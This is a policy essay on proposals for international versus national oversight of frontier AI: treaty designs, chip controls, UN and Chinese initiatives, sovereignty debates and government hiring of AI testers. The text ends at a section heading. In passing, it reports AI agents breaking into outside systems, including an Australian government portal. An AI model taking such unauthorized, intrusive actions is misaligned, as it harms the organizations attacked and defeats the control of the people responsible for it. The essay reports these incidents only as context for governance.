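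A country that acts alone pays the full cost of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries lead in AI and that a disaster would cost each of them $100 billion. Each could require precautions that cost its own industry $15 billion and make the disaster 10 percentage points less likely. A country acting alone would pay $15 billion for protection worth $10 billion to it, while its rival would get the same protection for nothing. If both acted, each would pay $15 billion for protection worth $20 billion.

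In this example a treaty helps only with precautions that cost between $10 billion and $20 billion. Each country should take cheaper precautions without waiting for the other, and more expensive ones aren't worth taking even together. Routine testing is probably cheap enough for a country to require by itself. A long pause in development is a better candidate for a treaty, because a country that pauses alone also risks losing its lead, which a joint pause would prevent.

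Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) argue in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that a government needs foreign help to find out who is training large models, because companies in several countries make AI chips and the machines that produce them. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned in September 2026 that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026)).

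The example of two rivals fits the United States and China best. Most countries have no frontier developer to slow down. They share the risk but have no say over the precautions, so they could want a treaty even if neither the United States nor China does.

### Agreeing on the science

Ho and colleagues describe four possible institutions, each with a different job. The least demanding is a Commission on Frontier AI, which would copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC has scientists assess published research but conducts none itself. Governments approve the summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dismiss the findings later.

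Ho and colleagues expect that the commission would have much less research to summarize than climate scientists do, and that governments would try to influence its conclusions. Speed is another problem. The IPCC takes more than five years to produce each full set of reports, and a report on frontier AI written at that pace would describe models no longer in use.

The UN already has a body of this kind, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It also has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. Both come from the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024. The dialogue first met in July 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

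The panel can publish faster than the IPCC. In November it released a short brief on helping countries build AI expertise, one day before a UN summit on the subject. But the panel can't inspect companies and the dialogue can't bind governments, so the UN can collect and discuss evidence but has no body responsible for acting on it.

### Setting standards

The second institution in the 2023 paper is an Advanced AI Governance Organization. It would write international safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check that they had done so. It is modeled partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel. ICAO sets standards that countries write into their own laws, and it audits the national regulators that inspect airlines.

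Trager and other co-authors later worked out how this could apply to AI. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. To get a certificate, a country would have to enforce the standards on its own developers and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. If a government let its companies skip the required tests, it would lose its certificate and the companies would lose foreign customers.

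The trade penalty is the most promising part of the design. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include a way to enforce them. The EU already does something similar on its own, since it can bar models that don't comply with the AI Act from the European market.

How well trade penalties work depends on which countries join, though. If 20 small countries refused to buy American models, they would probably suffer more than OpenAI would. The standards could also go out of date quickly, which Ho and colleagues consider one of the main obstacles to such an organization.

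### Inspecting developers and controlling chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear power peacefully. The AI agency would write safeguards and monitor whether developers followed them. It would also help members get access to frontier AI and share in its benefits. Unlike Trager's organization, it would examine individual companies and data centers as well as governments.

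Belfield would build the agency in five stages:

1. National institutes test a new generation of models.
2. They develop their Network so that they can share data and test together.
3. Governments use the international AI summits to agree on common safeguards.
4. The agency begins to monitor whether companies follow them.
5. It tries out inspections of data centers.

Two years later, governments have completed the first stage and part of the second. They have hardly begun the third, because the Network's guidance so far covers how to run tests but doesn't set safety requirements.

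The fourth stage could begin modestly, with an official checking whether a company had published the safety policy it promised, and then whether its security was as strong as the policy required. Supporters of a modest start can point to the IAEA, whose first safeguards, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. It now has 178 member countries and conducts intrusive inspections.

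The agency would need a way to punish countries that broke the rules. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, and in return they can get help with civilian nuclear technology. Under the chip agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would randomly check that chips were still where they should be.

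Belfield thinks chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers in the world, while the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

Critics of the nuclear comparison say that governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is, that software isn't a physical material, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that testing will produce the missing evidence, that training a frontier model involves very visible buildings and electricity use, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. The reply about software is convincing for training but not for finished models, because someone can copy one onto a few drives and a chip registry would not record it.

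Belfield also assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous computing power. If better methods let companies train them with less, or spread training across many small sites, the chip agreement would be much less effective.

### A treaty that could pause a model

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty, under which frontier development could continue as long as testers were satisfied with it. It begins with a compute threshold. National AI institutes would set the threshold together and revise it as the technology changed. Anyone training a model above it would face several duties:

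- The institutes would test the model at intervals during training, with deeper access than a customer gets.
- Accredited private auditors would examine the developer's security and its management of risk.
- Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report how much computing each one used.

Ideally, the treaty would cover military models as well as civilian ones. Scholefield and colleagues say it would have to include the United States and China to be effective. If the institutes decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, signatory governments would have to make sure its development paused.

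Treaty proposals set very different compute thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals with thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and the American FRONTIER Act would use 10²⁶. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²¹ operations to train GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, by Belfield's figures. The lowest proposed threshold would therefore have covered GPT-2, a 2019 model that often became incoherent within a page. Even the highest treaty threshold would have covered GPT-4, released in 2023.

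One reason to choose a low threshold is that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, according to estimates cited by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only 10²⁴ in four years, so a treaty with a fixed threshold would gradually stop covering models with the same dangerous skills. Lowering the threshold would keep them covered but also bring in many more developers, including universities, and the institutes would need far more staff to examine them.

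The hardest part of the treaty is deciding when a risk is unacceptable. UK AISI said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe two ways to handle this uncertainty. The researcher Righetti would design tests that give unmistakable evidence of danger, such as a controlled trial of whether novices with AI help could make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who also propose a treaty, would require developers to show that their models are safe.

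Who has the burden of proof would decide most real cases, because most test results are ambiguous. A model with unclear results would go ahead if testers had to prove danger, but pause if developers had to prove safety. The conditional treaty leans towards the stricter rule, since the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable. Current tests might never convince a careful institute. The proposal also has no rule for when two institutes reach opposite conclusions, which is likely if one is in the developer's home country.

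### Developing AI jointly

Some proposals would have governments build frontier AI themselves. The most drastic is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. MAGIC would be the world's only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban all other advanced AI development and share the benefits, but companies could still make narrow systems, such as ones that read medical scans.

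*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes that MAGIC's researchers hold security clearances and work in closed facilities on an isolated network. Under the proposal, a worldwide limit on training compute would keep everyone else behind, so that MAGIC's researchers would have no reason to hurry.

MAGIC would end the rivalry if everyone joined, because nobody would be left to race against. It would also give one organization a monopoly on what may be the most powerful technology in the world, and a thief or faction that gained control of it would have no equal. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately do not address whether governments would accept the ban or how to enforce it. Scholefield and colleagues reject any special treatment for an international laboratory, which would face the same audits as a company under their treaty.

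A newer plan for joint development, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), has almost the opposite purpose. It proposes that mid-sized economies build a frontier model together so that they don't have to depend on the United States or China. It warns that a country which relies on foreign models could lose access to them or have its data copied, and that a country which avoids them could fall behind economically and militarily. Several of the paper's 29 authors work at Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative.

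The plan's precedents are CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus, which European countries built up to compete with American aircraft makers. Airbus is the better comparison, because the partnership would enter a market that others dominate. It would be a difficult market to enter:

- The United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, and the other six G7 countries together had about 79,000, or one-fourteenth as much.
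- The leading computing cluster could cost $20.6 billion by 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025.
- The EU plans five large sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together they would have more than six times as many chips as those six countries had in 2025, though American companies are also building.

Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about talent. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent available to the plan, because it includes people who left for American companies long ago and might not want to return.

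The blueprint is doubtful as a safety measure. It does not ban other projects, so its first effect would be to add another competitor to the race. The hope behind it is that a successful partnership would give mid-sized countries more influence over international rules, which is possible but would take years.

Ho and colleagues suggest a more modest way to copy CERN. Their AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models to study how to make AI safe, without trying to build a rival model. But companies might refuse to share their best models, and the project could draw safety researchers away from where they are most useful.

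| Proposal | What it copies | Who would join | What members would have to do | What would trigger action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission on Frontier AI (Ho and colleagues) | IPCC | Any government | Take part in assessing the science | Nothing; it would only report |
| Certification of countries (Trager and others) | ICAO | Any government, above all those with large markets | Enforce common standards and restrict AI trade with uncertified countries | A country fails certification |
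| International AI Agency and chip agreement (Belfield) | IAEA and NPT | Countries that want advanced chips | Regulate large training runs and accept monitoring | A country breaks the safeguards and loses chip imports |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Audits in other high-risk industries | The United States, China and others | Audit models above a compute threshold | Institutes judge a risk unacceptable |
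| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | No existing body | Ideally every country | Ban all other advanced AI development | Someone else tries to build advanced AI |
| Joint development (Abecassis and colleagues) | CERN and Airbus | Mid-sized economies | Pool computing power, researchers and data | Nothing; it would not police others |

### What politicians and AI researchers have asked for

Public appeals are shorter than these designs and usually vaguer about what powers an oversight body would have. In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on things that no AI developer may do or allow, with "robust enforcement mechanisms" and the agreement in operation by the end of 2026. It calls for binding limits but doesn't list them or name a body to enforce them. With less than a month left, governments have no such agreement and are not negotiating one.

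The next appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from AI company employees, who asked the US government to help pace AI development. It had 1,171 signatures in July and later passed 1,300. The first signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The letter says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

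The letter's signatories ask the United States to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that research. They don't ask for a pause, a treaty or a new institution. They want governments to have the option of slowing development later. Because the signatories compete with each other, the letter is good evidence that they feel the pressure described in the argument for a treaty. It is weaker evidence about whether their companies would accept a particular limit.

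On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway published the appeal that comes closest to asking for a body with powers. It makes three requests, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

1. Companies should develop open safety procedures, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
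2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trustworthy evaluations.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call countries together when AI passes certain levels of capability.

The third request is for an institution that would combine parts of ICAO and the IAEA. It could summon governments to a meeting but apparently could not stop a model, and the signatories have promised only to explore the idea. The first request is addressed to companies, although only governments can make testing mandatory.

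The first list of signatories had the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India were missing. By 20 November the total had reached 32 countries and the Commission, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has a separate plan to broker a global AI agreement while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies.

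On 23 November, Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Guterres asked UN members to start discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" and to develop it within a year. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models.

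Three days earlier, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had ruled out the strongest form of oversight. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said, but something countries could use to build their own safety institutions. Guterres's appeal is therefore mainly a call for talks with a deadline. The summit had no negotiated outcome and did not cover military uses of AI.

A year is a short time even for that. The United States proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, but the IAEA didn't begin work until 1957. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to finish the work.

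President Macron told summit delegates by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the voluntary Paris declaration, and that companies should have to accept its principles before they could sell in a market (allAfrica). This requirement would work somewhat like the trade penalty in Trager's plan, but the principles are so general that a company could accept them without changing much.

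### China's organization

China has gone furthest in setting up a new institution. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty. The founding members include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, and the headquarters will be in Shanghai.

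WAICO's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". China's president, Xi Jinping, presented it as a response to developing countries' wish for a larger role, as Xinhua reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Its published aims do not include inspecting developers or limiting what they build, so on paper it is closer to a development agency than to the IAEA.

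The agreement gave WAICO founding members, but there has been no clear sign since July that they have ratified it or that the organization has begun work. Most public information about WAICO comes from Chinese state media, which have an obvious interest in making it look important.

Western governments may see WAICO as a rival to their own plans, but some countries want to belong to both groups. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised WAICO in Shanghai and signed the Finnish and Norwegian call two months later. Guterres also attended the Shanghai signing and called the organization a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023. A future UN framework might draw on both groups, but they would first have to agree on its purpose.

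### What smaller countries want

At Bridgetown, Mottley complained that small states often have no part in making the rules that affect them. When asked, she agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wants her government to be able to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and thinks this "kill switch" should be a condition of the sale.

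A kill switch would help if a model that Barbadian hospitals or ministries used malfunctioned. It would do little against an attacker abroad, who could keep using the same model there, and nothing against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Barbados is also a tiny market, so a company that disliked the requirement could decline to sell there. Barbados would have more bargaining power if the Caribbean countries made the demand together.

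Other requests concern practical capacity. Rich countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Gill cites. Since the World Bank counts roughly 25 low-income countries, most of them must have no team. A treaty that required members to report AI incidents within days would have little effect in a country with nobody assigned to detect them.

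The UN's scientific panel recommends that countries test models in their own languages, because models can be less safe in African languages and Caribbean creoles than in English. Participants at Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of AI processors. A pool wouldn't have to be huge to be useful for testing, since even the secure American test site that FAS proposes would need only a few hundred processors. A regional center that tested only released models would not need the same protection against spies as that site.

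Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to pay for such things. It resembles the third institution in the 2023 paper, a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would widen access to advanced AI as Gavi, an international partnership, does for vaccines. Ho and colleagues warn that the Collaborative might not be able to share its systems widely, because criminals could use the same general-purpose models that help clinics. A country without good internet access or trained staff might also get little benefit from these systems.

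Wider access could also conflict with the tougher treaty designs. Under Belfield's chip agreement, a country would need a certified regulator before it could import the most advanced chips. Germany or Japan could probably set one up in a few years. Sierra Leone would have to hire and train its regulators first, and until then the agreement would keep out the chips a regional testing center might need.

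## The case for keeping oversight national

Any international body would depend on national governments to carry out its decisions. If a treaty organization found a model in California too dangerous, American officials would have to stop it under American law. Supporters of national oversight think those officials should also make the decision. National governments have courts and security-cleared staff, and they can test a model against weapons secrets that they would not show a rival's inspectors. They can also act quickly, as the forced withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed.

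Mistakes may also be easier to correct under national oversight. If one country adopts a bad rule, others can see what happens and avoid it, whereas a bad treaty binds every member until they agree to change it. Someone who accepts these arguments can still support strict domestic regulation.

### What the US government objects to

*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) gives the fullest official version of the argument. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that AI governance has to serve the interests of particular people, "and so it must be local". He added, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He thinks that too many international meetings spread fear, and he blames fear for the world's failure to make full use of nuclear power.

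The nuclear example doesn't help his case much. National governments made most of the decisions to slow or abandon nuclear power, often after accidents, while the IAEA went on promoting it.

The administration does want international standards, but it wants them to be American. In 2025, the US Department of Commerce told the US center to guard against unnecessary foreign regulation and to help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". *America's AI Action Plan* calls for spreading American AI systems, hardware and standards worldwide. It also criticizes vague codes of conduct and Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

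On 19 November 2026, President Trump told foreign leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then rejected "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's report in Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) instead quotes the phrase as "globalist regulation", which would cover only international rules, whereas "robust" would also cover strict American laws. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) takes "robust" from White House press pool reports and notes that they mention no specific rule. Either wording rules out binding international control.

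A country can keep oversight national and still make agreements with individual governments. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in June that officials were discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, though they had not decided how. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

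US policy is less consistent about what other countries may do alone. In New Delhi, Kratsios told other countries that sovereignty includes "sovereign policies within your borders". The European Commission is applying such policies to OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked both companies whether their agents' break-ins affected organizations based in the EU. If every country may govern the AI used on its territory, the United States has little ground to complain about this. The Commerce Department's instruction makes sense only if the United States also gets to judge which foreign rules are unnecessary.

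### Who answers to the voters?

Armies, intelligence agencies and whole industries now depend on AI, so giving up control over it is a large concession for a government. Under the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, for example, foreign testers could help decide that the United States had to pause an American model. American voters could punish their president for complying, but they could not remove the foreign officials who took part in the decision. If the testers were wrong, the country might lose a model that its cyber defenders needed.

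However, national oversight leaves far more people without a vote. Kratsios himself says that about a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them live outside the United States. OpenAI's agents have hacked an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Australians can't vote out the American officials who oversee OpenAI, but an international agreement might at least give their government a say.

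A treaty can leave the final decision with elected leaders. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A similar clause would weaken an AI treaty, but a president who thought the testers were badly wrong could legally withdraw.

The Trump administration has already accepted one limit on its use of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent mentioned no inspectors or penalties, so the agreement is only a promise. But it concerns war, where governments usually guard their independence most closely. The administration seems to object more to outside bodies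 having authority over it than to mutual limits.

Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper from the Geneva-based ICT4Peace Foundation, argues that no country loses much by agreeing to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country's development. That is true of the disasters themselves, but a treaty would also stop models that testers only suspected could cause one, and some of those suspicions would be wrong. Countries would lose some national control, which is worth accepting only if the treaty prevents enough harm to make up for the false alarms.

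### Too slow, or steered by rivals

A world body would struggle to keep up with the technology. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in July 2026 and will next meet in May 2027, according to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026), a report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua. Open Chinese models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a hacking skill that only a few companies' models had at the first meeting could be available in a free, downloadable model well before the second.

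International oversight need not wait for diplomats to meet, though. The UN's 40-member scientific panel wrote its report for the July meeting in three months, and IAEA inspectors work all year under rules that governments revisit only occasionally. Regional regulators can be slow too. The European Commission may not open a formal investigation of the July break-in until January, according to Stanciuc. The American action against Fable was much quicker, partly because officials had almost no procedure to follow.

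The concern that rivals would exploit international oversight is harder to answer. In November 2025, Xi said that the organization that became WAICO could set governance rules, according to Dunya News' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. An article in Geopolitical Monitor argues that Beijing promotes shared governance to spread its technology and influence before Washington can set the agenda. If a world body gave each country one vote, China could try to win a majority with investment and free models. That majority could write rules that favor Chinese companies, or send inspectors who would take trade secrets from American laboratories.

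WAICO can't do this to the United States, which is not a member, but American absence doesn't stop China from influencing the countries that do join. The Action Plan lists countering Chinese influence in international bodies as a goal, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* observes that the administration is trying to minimize those bodies' role instead of countering China by leading in them. Axios (2025) also pointed out that the United States may be outside any agreement on how to respond when an AI disaster happens.

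Voting rules can give powerful countries some protection against being outvoted. At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend largely on economic weight, and the United States has enough of them to block the most important decisions. An AI body could require both American and Chinese consent before it ordered anything serious. But each country could then also protect its own companies from the body, which would leave it less able to act against a dangerous American or Chinese model.

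### Whose values and whose methods?

Governments disagree about free speech, privacy and surveillance, so a broad treaty on "safe AI" could bind every signatory to one country's views. A shared rule against harmful content, for instance, might require American companies to suppress speech that the First Amendment protects. The Action Plan criticizes codes of conduct partly for this reason.

Exporting American standards could have a similar effect. Kratsios says the United States wants to win "on the merits" and doesn't want to impose global standards. A country can in principle refuse an American standard more easily than a treaty it has ratified, but it would have less choice once its hospitals and ministries ran on American models.

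Common rules could also favour some companies' methods without naming any company. Suppose a treaty required developers to be able to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could comply, but one that publishes the weights could not. Such a rule would suit the leading American companies much better than the Chinese ones that release open models.

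Stauffacher's answer is to limit the binding part of an agreement to loss of control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods and incident reports, and keep full control of everything else, including rules on content, data and industrial policy.

The binding rules would apply to models trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations, ten to a hundred times the EU's threshold, that had also shown capabilities "well beyond the prior state of the art". Read literally, the second condition would cover the first model that could design a pathogen but might not cover a competitor's equally dangerous model six months later, because that model would no longer be well ahead of existing ones. A fixed list of dangerous capabilities would avoid this problem.

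Banking regulation is the precedent. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed that banks whose collapse would endanger the world economy should hold extra capital, be supervised more closely and have plans for orderly failure, but they left most other banking rules to each country. Stauffacher considers this approach a better model for AI than civil aviation, and it shows that countries can agree on the most dangerous cases without agreeing on everything.

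International banking regulation is weaker evidence for a binding AI treaty than for shared standards. The Basel Committee, which developed many of the international standards for banks, has no legal authority over any country, so national regulators have to write its standards into their own rules. People who want oversight to stay national could accept a similar arrangement for AI, in which countries share standards for the most dangerous models and each government supervises its own developers.

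A narrow agreement would remove most of the conflict over values, because no government wants strangers to be able to make a pathogen with an AI model, but the conflict over open models would remain. Stauffacher says that rules based on capability would apply identically to American, Chinese, European and open models, but identical rules can have very unequal effects. He also wants open models to become public goods for poorer countries. These two aims will clash once an open model crosses the capability threshold, which will happen soon if open models stay less than a year behind.

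### Three meanings of "sovereign AI"

Governments often say that they want "sovereign AI" without specifying what they want to control. Stauffacher divides the phrase into three claims:

| Claim | What the government wants | Conflict with international coordination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure | Its own or regional data centers, cloud services and computing power | Little |
| Capability | The ability to train frontier models at home | Serious, because competition makes safety limits less attractive |
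| Regulation | Its own rules on the use of AI, data and content | Serious under a broad treaty, small under a narrow one |

He treats infrastructure mainly as a matter of resilience. In June 2026, attacks on data centers in the Gulf disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the fighting. A country that keeps essential services on its own computers is better protected from this kind of disruption, and it can still follow common testing rules.

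Infrastructure may become a bigger problem than Stauffacher suggests. Some treaty designs depend on controlling a few suppliers of advanced chips. Bessent says that China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy because it is building its own supply, though he thinks China is probably many years behind. If China succeeds, withholding foreign chips will no longer be much of a penalty.

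The most visible disagreements come from countries wanting to set their own rules, but many of them don't matter for catastrophic risk. Germany and India can have different privacy laws and still agree that no model should help someone make a weapon. National rules conflict with international coordination only where they cover the same dangers as the treaty.

Capability sovereignty is the most difficult of the three. A government that has spent billions to catch up will not want to accept a limit just before it succeeds, especially if the leading countries trained their own models before the limit existed. It could reasonably suspect them of trying to protect their lead. Stauffacher would therefore offer access to AI in return for safety obligations, much as the nuclear powers promised help with peaceful technology under the nuclear treaty. He acknowledges that many developing countries think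 this promise was never properly kept, so the help would have to come early and be well funded.

### Why Europe, China and poorer countries want control

In Europe, the wish for national or EU control comes partly from dependence on an ally, the United States. The American order of June 2026 shut Europeans out of Anthropic's best models, and the Commission replied that such controls should not discriminate (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026)). British testers lost early access to new models in September. Helberg has warned that the EU's rules are driving American companies away and leaving Europe with a technological lag that it can't make up in years, but the loss of access in June resulted from an American order.

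China wants to be independent of American technology while selling its own abroad. Dawn (2025) reported that Beijing had adopted models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in a push for "algorithmic sovereignty". At the UN, Chinese diplomat Jia Guide defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). This definition suits China because its companies give away good models that the US government would prefer others not use.

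China's 2025 plan for AI governance combines a UN-based framework with "respect for national sovereignty", according to PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*. These are compatible as long as the UN framework doesn't involve inspecting Chinese laboratories. Xi's call in Shenzhen for AI to stay under human control, reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), is therefore only weak evidence that China would accept binding oversight.

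Many poorer countries mainly want a reliable supply of AI that they can adapt to their own needs. Kratsios offers them data centers built by American companies and promises, "They build it; it's yours." That may be true of the building and the chips, but the June order showed that Washington can still cut off foreigners' access to a closed model. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that Chinese open models appeal to countries worried about this, which can run and modify them without a contract with an American provider.

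Developing countries can want both more national control and more international oversight. In 2024, a UN advisory body counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that were not party to any of the major AI governance initiatives. If each government oversaw only its own developers, the US and Chinese governments would make most of the decisions about the models those countries use. Stauffacher wants donors to pay for developing countries' officials and researchers to take part in international negotiations.

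## Can governments hire and keep the experts?

Both national and international oversight need people who can test the models, and most of those people work for AI companies. Britain has shown that a government can hire a good number of them, since UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The US center is tiny, but it has never had the money to be much bigger, so its size doesn't tell us much about whether the US government can attract experts. Slow hiring looks like at least as serious a problem as low pay. There are very few figures on how long the experts stay.

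### The pay gap

In 2025, the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, capped salaries at $195,200. Salvador and colleagues compare this with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers in the AI industry, a figure from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay reports. An engineer earning that much would take a pay cut of at least 61% to move to even the best-paid General Schedule job. The cut would be far larger for top frontier researchers, who can earn millions or even tens of millions of dollars a year, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

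Bonuses narrow the gap only a little. An agency can add a bonus of up to 25% of salary, or 50% if the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, agrees. But salary and bonuses together can't normally exceed $250,600. A 25% bonus brings someone on the maximum salary within $7,000 of that limit, so a larger one would add little. OPM could, however, exempt certain AI posts from the limit.

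British pay is not much better. In 2025, UK AISI advertised jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, with a special allowance for technical staff making up about half of the top figure. At $1.34 to the pound, £145,000 is about $194,000, almost exactly the American maximum. The institute also recruits under special civil service rules. Salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco, so a British recruit probably gives up less than an American one. UK AISI's growth suggests that many capable people will accept this pay in return for interesting work and early access to new models.

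The US center has 20 to 30 staff, about as many as its budget allows. At the full cost per employee in IFP's plan for the center, $10 million a year pays for 28 people, or about 22 once the center has also paid for computing and contracts. The center's size is therefore weak evidence of how many experts would come if it could afford them. IFP's plan uses the General Schedule maximum as its average salary, so paying senior people more than junior ones would require some posts above the ordinary scale.

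### Why hiring takes months

Ordinary federal hiring involves public advertisements, formal ranking of candidates and set interview procedures. Agencies can skip much of this for technical AI jobs until 2028, because OPM has given them "direct-hire authority". Salvador and colleagues think the authority helps agencies choose candidates but not attract them.

Even the quicker hiring routes usually take three to six months, according to LawAI. Many jobs then require a security clearance. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes six months to more than a year. Some agencies let people start on an interim clearance, which can save several months, but others restrict people with interim clearances so heavily that they can do little useful work.

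Clearance requirements also exclude many of the best candidates. Foreign citizens can't normally get a clearance, and they earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. Past drug use can disqualify a citizen at one agency but not at another. People who already have a clearance may still wait weeks or months for a new employer to accept it.

Not every government job in AI safety requires a security clearance. According to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, some work at the US center, the Energy Department and the Treasury is unclassified. The center could therefore hire people to build ordinary tests of models without waiting for clearances, and reserve its cleared staff for work on weapons secrets.

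Federal hiring teams are another bottleneck. Officials and outside experts told LawAI that these teams are often short of staff and don't know enough about AI to judge candidates. For instance, some good safety researchers have only a bachelor's degree, and a filter for advanced degrees would reject them.

### The Tech Force

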